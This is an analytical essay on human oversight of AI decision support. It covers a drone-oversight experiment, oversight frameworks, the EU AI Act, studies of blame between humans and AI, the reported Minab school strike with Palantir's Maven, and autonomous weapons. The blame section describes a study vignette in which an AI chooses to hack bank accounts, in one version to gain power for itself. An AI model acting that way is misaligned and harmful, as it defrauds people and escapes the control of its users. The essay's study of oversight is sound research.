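*Give Me a Choice* (Faas, Bergs and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper on the same experiment, suggests that fewer options did help at first. In its statistical model, people with six actions started about 16 percentage points less accurate than people with two, but the gap had almost closed by the ninth flight. The paper also reports that people with one action felt less autonomous and found the task less meaningful than people with two or six, and that these differences grew during the session,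 which involved only about ten minutes of overseeing the drone.

### A crash nobody could prevent

On the tenth flight, no participant had the control that moral responsibility requires, regardless of how many actions they could select. The participants with one action therefore judged their responsibility for the crash more accurately, and the others overestimated theirs. The groups differed on that flight only in how many useless actions they could select, although Faas and colleagues write that participants felt morally responsible only when they had a meaningful choice. A company that wanted its overseers to accept blame could perhaps get the same effect by giving them two buttons that don't work. Faas and colleagues warn designers against offering such pseudo-choices.

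The first nine flights may also explain part of the difference. People with one action had hardly ever crashed before the tenth flight, and software they couldn't overrule had chosen the action that led to the crash. Most of the others had made mistakes and had read after each one why the drone crashed, so they had some reason to assume that the last crash was their fault too. An experiment could separate the effect of earlier crashes from that of having no choice by making the software fail earlier as well.

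The gain in accuracy depends just as much on the software being perfect for nine flights. If it had offered the right action only half the time, the one-action group could have saved no more than half of the drones, whatever they noticed on the screen. They could reject the offered action, but doing so would not have saved the drone. Participants in all groups rarely rejected every action, doing so 50 times in about 2,700 decisions according to the counts for each group, or 44 times according to the paper's discussion.

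The question about responsibility is also ambiguous, because participants may have been thinking of causes, duties or blame. Faas and colleagues infer from the ratings of the software that people treated it as a moral agent, but participants may have meant only that it was a cause, just as people say a worn tyre was responsible for an accident without thinking it deserves punishment. The paper's abstract reports that judgements of the AI's and the developer's responsibility did not change between groups. The results support this for the developer, but they show a significant difference in the AI's ratings between the groups with one action and with six.

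Most participants had presumably never flown a drone, and nothing was at stake for them. They faced ten emergencies in one session, while an overseer at work may wait weeks for one. A professional may also feel bound by the duties of her job even when she has only one button to press. The 2024 paper suggests that losing choices might bother expert pilots more than people who usually oversee machines, but the experiment included neither group.

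### Conditions of effective oversight

How responsible an overseer feels doesn't show whether she is responsible. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) proposes four conditions that a person must meet to oversee a system effectively. In the paper, the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk, and the conditions are what a person needs to do that reliably.

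| Condition | What the overseer needs | The drone overseer with one action | What an explanation can add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal power | A way to change what the system does, or its effects | She can approve or reject, but rejecting doesn't save the drone | Nothing, unless there is a working option she has overlooked |
| Epistemic access | Enough knowledge of the risk and of how to reduce it | She sees the readings but not why the software ruled out the other actions | The software's reasons, its limits and the likely effects of each action |
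| Self-control | The ability to decide freely, stay attentive and carry out her decision | Her attention may drift during a long, uneventful shift | Very little |
| Fitting intentions | The wish to reduce the risk | She may stop caring if the work seems pointless | Very little |

Sterz and colleagues define moral responsibility by the first three conditions, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible person with fitting intentions. Each condition can be met to a greater or lesser degree, and how much is enough depends on the system. A worker beside a factory robot may need a stop button, while someone checking an admissions program may only need to be able to disregard its recommendation.

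They distinguish pseudo-options, which make no relevant difference, from real options that are merely unattractive. Stopping a whole production line is a real option, though a costly one. A broken stop button is a pseudo-option, and so is a right to object if nobody acts on objections. Faas and colleagues also count rejecting all the drone's actions as a pseudo-option, because that could not resolve the emergency.

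Sterz and colleagues list 16 factors that help or hinder oversight. In their table, making a system understandable helps only with epistemic access, whereas training can help with all four conditions. They also warn that if an overseer has to file a report whenever she overrides the software, but not when she agrees with it, she may let a bad recommendation through because she doubts she could justify her objection.

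*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) instead judges oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. By that measure, the one-action group did best, because it saved the most drones. But a timer that automatically pressed the only available button would have saved at least as many, so the group's result is due to the software. A fair test would have to compare results with and without the person.

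Their framework sets out three increasingly demanding ways oversight can reduce harm. A person can take over when the system fails, detect its errors, or work with it so well that together they do better than either alone. The drone experiment mostly tested the first. It could show little about error detection because the software made an error only on the last flight, when spotting it could not have helped.

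Gaube and colleagues also separate oversight into layers. Someone in the real-time layer corrects individual outputs, people in a systemic layer watch performance over many cases and redesign or retrain the system, and a compliance layer enforces regulations and contracts. With the one-action drone, nearly all the power is in the systemic layer, where people decide which actions the software may remove. They have time to study an explanation and the means to act on it. If tests show that the software sometimes removes the only safe action in strong wind, they can restore the other buttons, but the overseer, who has only seven seconds, cannot. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the ability to prevent it, which can leave them in a moral crumple zone.

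### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act will legally require human oversight of high-risk systems, including many used in recruitment, credit assessment and law enforcement. Article 13 requires the provider, the company that supplies the system, to make it transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret and appropriately use its output. The provider must also supply instructions covering the system's accuracy, limitations, known risks and human oversight measures. The article doesn't prescribe a particular kind of explanation.

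Article 14 says that people must be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use, with the aim of preventing or minimising risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the provider must enable the overseer to:

- understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor it for faults;
- remain aware of the tendency to rely on its output too much;
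- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or bring the system to a safe halt with a stop button or similar procedure.

The first three concern what the overseer knows and the last two concern what she can do, so a provider could not comply just by adding explanations. Article 26 also requires the organisation using the system to give its overseers the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Sterz and colleagues point out that Article 14 barely addresses intentions, and that it mentions the system's output but not its input, although an overseer may need to understand both. A recruiter who can read an applicant's score but doesn't know which records went into it may miss an obvious mistake.

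It is unclear whether the one-action drone would comply with the Act. The overseer can disregard the software's recommendation, as the fourth point requires, but only by letting the drone crash. Faas and colleagues suggest that limiting people to approving or ignoring recommendations might comply, but they also agree with Sterz and colleagues that oversight based on pseudo-choices should not. Both positions could be right for different systems, since ignoring a recommendation is a real option when doing nothing is safe, as it may be in recruitment.

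The word "effectively" will be hard to enforce. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes how hard it is to define when oversight is effective, when overseers recognise their own automation bias, and when they understand a system well enough. *Automation bias in the AI Act* (2025) adds that the Act focuses on providers and does not adequately address design and context as causes of this bias. The experiments on overreliance suggest that warning overseers about it would be a weak safeguard if they have no time to check anything.

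None of these duties applies yet, because an amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. According to the National Law Review, the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems will now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028.

The 2024 paper on the drone experiment treats the operation of autonomous drones as high-risk under the Act, though it adds that the legal position is not yet certain. The Act as adopted in 2024 lists drones among the aviation products to which Article 14 does not apply directly. EU aviation rules are supposed to take Article 14's requirements into account instead. The Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it gives the operator of a military drone no right to an explanation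 or a stop button.

### Whom observers blame

After a crash, other people will judge the overseer too, and experiments have given conflicting results on whether they blame the person or the machine. *Semi-Autonomous Cars*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, describes a study in which almost 5,000 people judged accidents in cars that a human and a machine drove together. When both had made mistakes, respondents blamed the human more.

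Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, report a similar tendency in four studies with 1,801 participants in total. Participants read a story about a bank employee who processed loans with either an AI system or a human colleague. In the story, an audit found that the team had made a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants or lending more than clients could repay. Participants did not learn which partner was at fault, and they divided responsibility between the two on a slider from 0 to 100. In some versions, they imagined being the employee.

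| Study and mistake | Whose responsibility | Share with an AI partner | Share with a human partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Discrimination | Their own | 47.8 | 40.8 |
| 2: Falsified client finances | Another employee's | about 65 | 51.4 |
| 2: Filing error | Another employee's | 65.0 | 53.8 |
| 3: Loans too large to repay | Their own | 58.9 | 48.5 |
| 4: Discrimination | Another employee's | 64.1 | 55.1 |
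| 4: Discrimination | Their own | 55.6 | 45.3 |

In every comparison, the human's share of the blame was 7 to 14 points higher with an AI partner than with a human one. In the first study, people gave themselves slightly less than half of the blame even when their partner was an AI, but this was still more than they did with a human colleague, whom they found easier to blame.

Nyilasy and colleagues think this happens because people see an AI as having less autonomy, or freedom to choose. In the second study, perceived autonomy statistically accounted for a little under half of the effect. This is only suggestive, because participants rated autonomy after assigning responsibility and may have adjusted one answer to fit the other. The researchers found no sign that beliefs about the AI's mental abilities or threats to people's self-worth explained the effect. They did not preregister the studies,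 so readers cannot check the analyses against an advance plan.

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, found that people often blame the AI. In the study's story, a user and an AI system contribute to the hacking of bank accounts. About 160 people each read one of three versions, which differed in who chose the goal and the means, and rated the user and the AI separately on a scale from 0 to 100.

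| Who decided | Blame for the AI | Blame for the user | AI as cause | User as cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user chose both the goal and the hacking | 47.4 | 86.7 | 62.2 | 82.0 |
| The user asked for money; the AI chose the hacking | 73.7 | 49.7 | 79.5 | 50.9 |
| The AI chose both the goal and the hacking | 73.2 | 49.4 | 78.1 | 48.0 |

The AI carried out the hacking in all three versions, but participants blamed it more than the user only when it had also chosen to hack. Whether it had also chosen the larger goal made almost no difference. In further experiments, Carro and Lagnado reversed the roles, and people judged the human to be more of a cause than an AI that had done the same thing. When they added the AI's developer to the story, participants saw the developer as an important cause and judged the user, but not the AI, to be less of a cause than before.

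Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, found no such preference for blaming humans. In three studies with 628 people, they described humans and machines acting independently in driving, medicine and military decisions. Participants blamed whichever agent had broken a norm, and they blamed humans and machines to the same extent. In the third study, more blame for one agent meant less for the other, regardless of which was the machine.

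Much of the disagreement probably comes from what participants knew. In Nyilasy and colleagues' stories, nobody could tell who had made the mistake, so participants had to rely on their general ideas about people and machines. Carro and Lagnado specified who had decided what, and Meier and colleagues specified who had broken a norm, so their participants could judge what each agent had done. The agents also had different roles. The bank's AI was an employee's partner in a workplace with rules, while Carro and Lagnado's AI committed a crime on its own initiative in two of the three versions. In both sets of studies, participants tended to assign more responsibility to the agent that seemed freer to choose.

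The scales, comparisons and wording of the questions matter too. On a shared slider, each point taken from the AI goes to the human, even if a participant thinks both are fully responsible. Separate ratings can both be high, as they were for causality when the user ordered the hacking. In that case, participants rated the AI 15 points higher for causality than for blame. Nyilasy and colleagues compared an employee working with an AI to one working with a human colleague, whereas Carro and Lagnado compared a user with an AI in the same story. Both findings could hold for a single accident, because the AI could get more than half of the blame while the human still got more than if she had worked with another person.

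A drone overseer who has only one button might feel little responsibility for a crash that observers largely blame on her. Observers who know only that a person and an AI system were jointly in charge may assume that the person was free to act differently. A log of which actions she could select, and which of them would have worked, would correct that assumption. It might also show that she ignored a safe action.

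None of these experiments varied only the explanation and measured blame, so whether such information would change how much people blame her is still a guess. Carro and Lagnado's last two versions come closest. In one the AI hacks the accounts to carry out the user's request, and in the other it does so to gain power for itself. Blame hardly differed between them, but they changed who set the goal as well as the AI's reasons. Omeiza and colleagues' experiment on self-driving cars did vary the explanation, but it tested how well people assigned accountability, not how much they blamed anyone. A direct test could show different groups the same drone crash with no explanation, an accurate one or a plausible false one, and ask separately who caused the crash, whose job it was to prevent it and who deserves blame.

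## The 2026 strike on a school in Minab and AI support for targeting

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. US military records listed the site as a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Like the drone overseer, the people who approved the target used software that helped narrow down their choices. Investigators have since asked how much those people relied on it.

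### What is known about the strike

The Pentagon has not published a final report on the strike. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command (Centcom), which conducted the attack, ordered an investigation that began in March. Most of what the public knows about its findings comes from unnamed officials who spoke to Bloomberg for an article in the Los Angeles Times, *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). They said in September that the report had been nearly complete for several months. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* cites a July CNN report that the military had also delayed a related review of the intelligence.

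In October, advisers to Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth told Pentagon staff that the report on the strike would not be published until after the midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. On 22 November, after the elections, the Russian regional site 72news.ru reported, citing The Atlantic, that the causes of the strike were still unexplained (*Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии*, 2026).

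There is little doubt that the United States fired the missiles. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that weapons analysts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk missile, which Iran does not possess. Military Times reports that US military investigators have said American forces probably carried out the strike. The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility, and President Trump at first blamed Iran.

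The death toll is less certain. Bloomberg reports more than 150 people killed, at least 123 of them children. Military Times cites UN and Iranian officials for a toll of at least 168, more than 100 of them under 12. The Iranian daily Tehran Times, in *Ex-top aide urges Hegseth to quit over Iran war as Pentagon unravels*, gives 156 dead, including at least 120 children, without naming a source. 72news.ru gives more than 170. *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (Frankel, 2026) called the attack the deadliest reported strike of the war.

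### The Maven Smart System

A decision-support system is software that supplies information or recommendations to a person who formally decides. Armed forces now use AI to help choose targets, decide how much force to use and judge whether the likely civilian harm is acceptable, according to Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). The US military's main system of this kind is the Maven Smart System, made by Palantir. It combines more than 150 data inputs for commanders, and staff use it for tasks ranging from choosing targets to coordinating operations.

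The military calls the steps that a proposed target goes through the kill chain. These steps have traditionally involved intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeting staff, lawyers, commanders and the crews who launch the weapons. Maven is used between the initial intelligence and the later reviews. Officials told Bloomberg that before the attack on Iran, Maven cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to several minutes. That work includes assessing whether each target serves the aims of the operation.

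Staff entered the Minab site into Maven along with other potential targets, and it was among the targets recommended for the first day. Maven may have ranked the sites itself, or staff may have used it to sort them by priorities they had set, so the recommendation doesn't establish that an algorithm picked out the school. The Pentagon has not disclosed how Maven was used, what the approvers saw on their screens, whether the display gave the age of the record, or how long anyone looked at it. On 12 March, more than 120 House Democrats asked whether the military had used Maven to identify the school as a target. The Pentagon still has not answered publicly.

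### How an old record reached the target list

The school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound, and the military's main intelligence database never recorded the change. Amnesty International, cited by Military Times, found from satellite images that a wall separating the school from the base appeared between 2013 and 2016. Commercial images from 2018 show brightly painted walls, a football pitch and markings for children's games. Reuters found that the school had its own website and was active on social media.

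The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* cites a New York Times finding that targeting officials used satellite images about seven years old, which did not show the school. The finding is hard to reconcile with the commercial images, because a picture taken in 2019 should have shown the wall and the football pitch. Perhaps the officials' images were older than reported, or perhaps they showed the buildings and nobody recognised them as a school. Investigators would need to know which happened to tell whether the mistake was in supplying the images or in reading them.

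At least one intelligence analyst noticed that the site had changed and logged remarks about it in 2019, but in a system that was not connected to the database that informs targeting.

Before the strike, nobody from the Pentagon's civilian harm mitigation teams reviewed the site. These teams map the civilians around a target and look for less dangerous ways to attack it. Hegseth had cut several of them by about 90%, to fewer than 20 people in total, and Centcom's team had gone from ten people to one. Officials said planners had also decided not to involve the teams. Their review had become routine but was not mandatory, and it might not have caught the mistake.

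Some Centcom staff expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. Why they expected this is unclear.

### The dispute over AI's part

Palantir told Bloomberg that it is not responsible for the quality of the data in Maven or for detecting faulty intelligence, and that nothing shows its software caused the mistake. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for data quality. They added that users of such tools often come to expect things the contracts don't promise.

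Old data and poor checking can cause such a disaster without AI. In 1999, American forces mistook the Chinese embassy in Belgrade for a building that belonged to a Yugoslav arms agency and bombed it, killing three people. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, told Congress that military databases still listed the embassy at its former address, and that one intelligence officer had doubted the target but failed to stop the attack.

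AI might have prevented the Minab strike. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace testified at a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026 (the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*) that AI can help verify intelligence and detect changes in images. Since the strike, Palantir has added a function to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind a target, and a person familiar with the work says it has already caught some anomalies. If so, the check was probably feasible before February, though this doesn't show that Palantir had a duty to provide it.

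Critics point to the pace and volume of the attacks. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA told the hearing that AI can compress the kill chain until it is hard to determine whether anyone exercised real discernment before a strike. When staff spent hours on a target list, they had more time to notice details such as a football pitch with children's markings beside a naval base.

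This argument is partly inference. The officials who described the investigation said the administration's demand for an overwhelming assault had shortened the time for finalising targets. Software may have made it possible to meet that demand, but nobody has published how many targets the same staff could have prepared without Maven. The Guard's naval division was a high priority for Centcom, so the Minab site might have been on a much shorter target list too.

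Commanders could also have spent the time that Maven saved on checking targets. Suppose it takes 15 minutes to compare a target's record with a recent image. Checking a thousand targets would then take ten people 25 hours each, but it would take one person 250 hours, or 25 ten-hour days. On these invented figures, cutting the staff did more to rule out checking than the software's speed did.

The officials described an accumulation of small decisions, which seems the most likely explanation. Their claim of overreliance on AI is plausible but weakly supported, because it comes from anonymous summaries of an unpublished report. The summaries don't show how many people relied too much on Maven or whether the person who approved the target was one of them.

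The reported overreliance also differs from the kind measured in the experiments on operators, where people accepted a wrong recommendation. Some Centcom staff apparently took the absence of a warning as evidence that a record was sound, which makes sense only if the software checks for outdated records. A display could prevent this misunderstanding by distinguishing "checked, no problem found" from "not checked".

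### Data provenance and other explanations

Data provenance is information about where a piece of data came from, who created or changed it, when, and from what other data. The World Wide Web Consortium, which sets technical standards for the web, adds that people can use this information to judge whether the data are reliable. For a target, provenance would include the source of the classification, the date of the images it was based on, and when anyone last verified the classification.

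Suppose the commander had asked why the Minab site was on the list. A correct answer would have been that it was a Revolutionary Guard naval facility and that such facilities were a priority for the first day. This explanation is faithful, because it reports what put the site on the list, yet it would have made the false record more convincing. These are invented examples of what different explanations might have told her:

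| Explanation | What it might have told the commander | How it could have affected her decision |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the ranking | The site is a Guard naval facility, a first-day priority | It repeats the false classification |
| Contrastive answer | This site matters more than a radar station because the Guard's navy threatens shipping | It compares two targets and assumes that both are military |
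| Confidence | High, because several inputs agree | It may increase her trust in the record |
| Counterfactual | Without its military classification, the site would not be on the list | It shows how much depends on the classification, but not that it is wrong |
| Data provenance | Someone classified the site years ago; nobody has verified it since; an analyst reported changes in 2019 | It gives her a reason to order a new image before she decides |
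| Event record | Who entered, reviewed and approved the target, and when | Little before the strike, though it helps investigators afterwards |

Confidence is particularly risky in a system that combines many inputs. If five databases copied one old entry, their agreement would look like independent confirmation. Provenance records could show that all five had the same source.

The record's history would not automatically have revealed the analyst's note, because a history contains only what people or software have linked to the record, and the note was in a separate system. To find contrary evidence, the military would have had to connect the two systems or search both for every target.

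A date on the screen might not have been enough either. In the first RoboLeader experiment, showing a report's age cancelled the benefit of giving a reason. Many military buildings stay in use for decades, so a commander with hundreds of old records might come to ignore their dates. A specific warning would be more useful, such as a notice that a wall now separates this building from the base. The system could also block approval until someone had examined a recent image.

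The public doesn't know whether Maven displayed the record's age. If it did, and people overlooked the age or decided that it didn't matter, a good part of the responsibility would move from the display's designers to its users and to those who left them so little time.

### Precautions and command responsibility

The law of armed conflict makes people responsible for verifying targets, whatever software they use. Article 57 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions applies to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must do everything feasible to verify that a target is not civilian, and must choose weapons and methods that minimize harm to civilians as far as feasible. If it becomes apparent that the target is not military, those in charge must cancel or suspend the attack. Under Article 52, if there is doubt about whether a school is being used for military purposes,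 attackers must presume that it isn't.

The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts a duty to take feasible precautions. In a 2023 revision of its law-of-war manual, the Pentagon also told commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives.

"Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances at the time, so a tribunal should not judge a commander by what emerged later, but it can ask what she could have found out. In September 2026, a UN fact-finding mission concluded that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence". According to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, the mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate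 attacks. The finding is not binding. A White House spokeswoman responded that the UN Human Rights Council, which had received the mission's report, had "accomplished nothing for human rights".

The phrase "beyond negligence" matters because a careless mistake is not usually a war crime. Lawyers disagree about whether recklessness, which means knowingly taking an unjustified risk, is enough. After American forces destroyed a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, the US military disciplined 16 people but said no war crime had occurred, because nobody had meant to attack a hospital. On that view, an officer who sincerely believed the Minab school was a naval base might not have committed a crime, even if she failed in her duty to verify the target. The United States could still owe reparations, because a state is responsible for its forces' violations even if no court convicts anyone.

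Command responsibility, a separate rule, makes commanders criminally liable for their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. The test of knowledge varies between treaties and courts. If each person in the kill chain made an honest error, there may be no crime for the commander to answer for, which is a legal form of the problem of many hands. But if she decided on the attack herself, she also had her own duty to take precautions.

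Provenance matters to both rules because both depend on what a commander had reason to know. If her screen had shown that nobody had verified the site for a decade, she could hardly claim that she had no reason to check, but she would have a much better excuse if someone had entered a false, recent verification date and the screen had shown that instead.

Cutting staff may also reduce what the law's "feasible" standard demands of those who remain, because one person can check far fewer targets than ten can. The official who made the cuts may not have planned any attack, in which case he may be held to account only through politics. In November, Representative Thomas Massie, a Republican, introduced articles of impeachment against Hegseth, including a charge that he had dismantled civilian protections. Tehran Times reports that the House halted the articles for the time being by voting 211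 to 204 to send them to a committee.

### Why an approval does not prove judgement

The Ukrainian AI-governance researcher Anna Mysyshyn told the September hearing that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". A click records that an authorized person approved a target at a certain time. That person may have studied the file for an hour, or may have approved it unread, assuming that the analysts, the lawyers or Maven had already verified it. If everyone in the kill chain made the same assumption, the log could contain a full set of approvals for a target that nobody had checked.

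The hearing opened with an example of real judgement. In Kirkuk in 2004, the US squad leader Nick Ellison came across two young men firing a machine gun from a car. He made eye contact with one of them, saw that the man was panicking and ordered his soldiers to hold fire. The men were celebrating their brother's wedding. Ellison had his own information, which contradicted the obvious classification of the men as a threat, and he had the power to stop the attack.

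A commander who approves a missile strike from a distant headquarters may have nothing comparable. If all her information comes through one system, her calculated share in the decision is close to zero under Douer and Meyer's model, even though the strike requires her approval. A recent image that someone else had examined, or a call to an analyst who knew the area, could give her independent grounds for a decision.

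Better evidence that the approver exercised judgement would include how long she had the file open, whether she looked at the images and their dates, what questions she asked, and how often she sent targets back. It would also include what happened to officers who delayed a strike, since officers may not use their right to object if doing so ends careers. None of this is conclusive, because if a rule required approvers to keep each file open for five minutes, some would simply wait. An investigator could ask the approver why she thought the site was a naval base, and check whether she could give any reason besides its presence on the list.

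The Pentagon's 2023 directive on human judgement in the use of force covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, so it does not settle how much judgement people must exercise when software helps them choose targets.

### Establishing AI's role afterwards

Joseph Chapa, a former military officer who studies military ethics, urged policymakers to ask whether anyone can audit an AI system's decisions afterwards. He told the hearing that systems based on statistical inference can produce very different outputs after small changes to their inputs, and that investigators may struggle to reconstruct how the more complex ones reached a recommendation. To rerun a recommendation, investigators would need at least the exact software version and data from the day it was made. If the military had since corrected the Minab entry without keeping the old one, a rerun would probably leave the school off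 the list.

Investigators of the Minab strike could answer several questions more easily than they could reconstruct a model's calculation. They have already traced the school's old classification and the analyst's note without interpreting any model. Logs, if the military kept them, could show who entered the site into the system, whether the software or a person ranked it, and which screens the approvers opened. Interviews could establish who expected Maven to find outdated records, and why. Investigators could also rerun the original list with only the school's classification corrected. If the site then dropped off the list, they would know that the recommendation had depended on the false record, but not whether a slower process without Maven would have caught the error.

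The larger obstacle may be that the Pentagon doesn't routinely collect this evidence. Klasing testified that the military has limited ability to determine whether AI contributed to wrongly targeting civilians. In May, the Defense Department's inspector general found that the department's programme for reducing civilian harm had lost staff, that funding for a platform to manage data on such harm had ended, and that a senior steering committee had stopped meeting. Feldstein asked to what extent the Pentagon was verifying the accuracy of its thousands of strikes, and recommended reviews after operations to find out whether AI-assisted systems had identified the intended targets correctly and whether their errors had killed civilians.

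Klasing proposed that the Pentagon's annual reports to Congress on civilian casualties should state whether AI was involved. This would be a modest improvement, but a yes or no would reveal little about a system now used in most targeting work. The reports would be more useful if they specified what the software did, which data it used and who checked the data. *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) has since set out questions for defence officials about AI in targeting and the safeguards against civilian harm.

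Deborah Brown of Human Rights Watch noted that information about military uses of AI has often come from journalists and whistleblowers, as it has for Minab. Congress is considering bills to force the release of the investigation's report. The House version would require the Pentagon to send the report to the armed services committee within 30 days of completion. This gives the Pentagon some control over the deadline, since it still described the investigation as ongoing in October.

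## Autonomous weapons and whether commanders need explanations

Once a person activates an autonomous weapon, it selects and attacks a target without further approval, whereas somebody approved the strike on the school in Minab. As Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) points out, the person who activates the weapon may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. If she can't call it back, she makes her last decision before launch.

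A 2025 UN draft on autonomous weapons would have required their effects to be "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to those responsible for their use" (quoted in Wood 2026, *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*). The UN expert group that wrote the draft left this wording out of the text it adopted in September 2026. How much commanders lose by the omission depends on what they need to know before a launch and whether they could learn it another way.

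### The Red Cross's argument from predictability

A commander who launches an autonomous weapon has the same duty to verify targets and take feasible precautions as the people who approved the Minab strike. She must also judge whether the likely harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. These are judgements about a particular attack at a particular time and place.

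The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) warns that autonomous weapons make it hard for commanders to reach the judgements that the law requires, because people struggle to predict and limit what the weapons will do. Suppose a commander releases one over a valley for an hour. To judge the risk to civilians, she has to estimate how many vehicles it will attack, how well it tells a tank from a bus, and who is likely to be nearby. If she can't, she has not made the required judgement, even if the weapon hits only enemy soldiers.

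The ICRC contrasts autonomous weapons with a bullet, whose path is predictable, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*. The ICRC wants a treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and restricts the rest. In a working paper, the ICRC (2026) also proposes limiting their targets to "military objectives by nature". A tank is military by nature, whereas a house becomes a target only if, for example, fighters are using it. This limit would spare commanders some of the hardest predictions, because a tank's status depends much less on what is happening around it.

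The argument supports explanations only indirectly. A commander needs to predict a weapon's effects, and understanding its mechanism may not be enough. A soldier who lays a landmine can understand how it works but can't know who will step on it. An opaque weapon might be more predictable than a landmine if it had passed thorough tests and searched a small area of empty desert for ten minutes.

### What the US directive requires

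The United States opposes a binding treaty but has its own rules. The Pentagon issued a directive on autonomy in weapons in 2012 and revised it in 2023. The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

The 2023 version requires weapons to be readily understandable to trained operators, give them transparent feedback on the system's status, and have clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The 2012 version applied similar requirements to the interface between people and machines, but called for "traceable" feedback (Puscas, 2022, *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, UN Institute for Disarmament Research).

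A weapon could have a clear display and still be hard to predict. "Armed, searching, 14 minutes left" is transparent feedback on status, but the commander can't tell from it whether the weapon might mistake a bus for a tank. Puscas also warns that people may take "readily understandable" to mean simple. Many engineers who study how people work with complex machines think a simple display only hides the complexity.

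A complicated display can be just as dangerous. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Puscas, the ship's overloaded display gave them the false impression that the aircraft was descending towards them, and they trusted the system too much to question its identification of the airliner as a fighter.

### Tracking and tracing

Richard Moyes of the British campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013, when he called on the UK government to regulate autonomous weapons. The idea is that people should keep enough understanding and influence to answer for what a weapon does, but the group said little about how much is enough. In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for such control.

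The first, tracking, requires a system to respond to the relevant human moral reasons. These include plain facts, such as whether an object is a tank. A weapon that holds fire when enemy soldiers raise a white flag is tracking a reason to stop, while one that registers only heat and movement is not.

The second, tracing, requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and recognises her own moral responsibility for its effects.

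An explanation mainly helps with tracing, because it can give the commander the understanding that tracing requires, but it can't make a weapon track reasons. Suppose a faithful explanation shows that a weapon fired because it detected a hot engine and a steel hull, and that a white flag played no part. The commander now knows that the weapon ignores surrender. If she launches it again among soldiers who may surrender, she better satisfies the tracing condition, but the weapon still fails at tracking and she deserves more blame. Explanations can also provide evidence about tracking. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want people to be able to verify that a system responds to reasons, and engineers could start by rerunning the scene with and without the flag.

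They concluded that autonomous weapons would fail the tracking condition, because they cannot follow the reasoning that international law requires or adjust to everything morally relevant around them. Wood replies that we control many things that don't track our reasons. He imagines a thermostat that learns to keep his office comfortable for him. One day he wears a thick sweater, so the thermostat cools the room, which could make a visiting colleague with a medical condition ill. The thermostat has no information about the colleague, but Wood thinks that it is still under his control and that he is at fault for forgetting the colleague. No law requires a weapon to respond to reasons, either.

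The two positions are closer if the "system" includes the people who use the weapon. If a commander keeps an anti-tank weapon away from farms, the system as a whole responds to the presence of farmers, although the weapon itself can't. But if nobody can contact the weapon after launch, the system can't respond to a farmer who arrives ten minutes later.

### Handlers and dogs

Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, argues that soldiers can work responsibly with systems whose inner workings they don't understand. His argument runs roughly as follows:

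1. Trust has several parts. People may ask whether a system is capable, reliable, sincere or ethical, and the answers can differ. A weapon may hit vehicles reliably and take no account of the civilians beside them.
2. War rewards systems that adapt to their surroundings, and these are becoming harder to understand. Many may never be transparent.
3. Explanations don't remove the need for trust, because users also have to trust the explanation. A system that gives wrong explanations may lose more trust than one that gives none.
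4. An opaque system can earn trust. If it succeeds in many different tests, and holds fire whenever the target is unclear or many civilians are at risk, users have reason to consider it capable, reliable and even, loosely speaking, ethical. People also trust one another without seeing into each other's minds.
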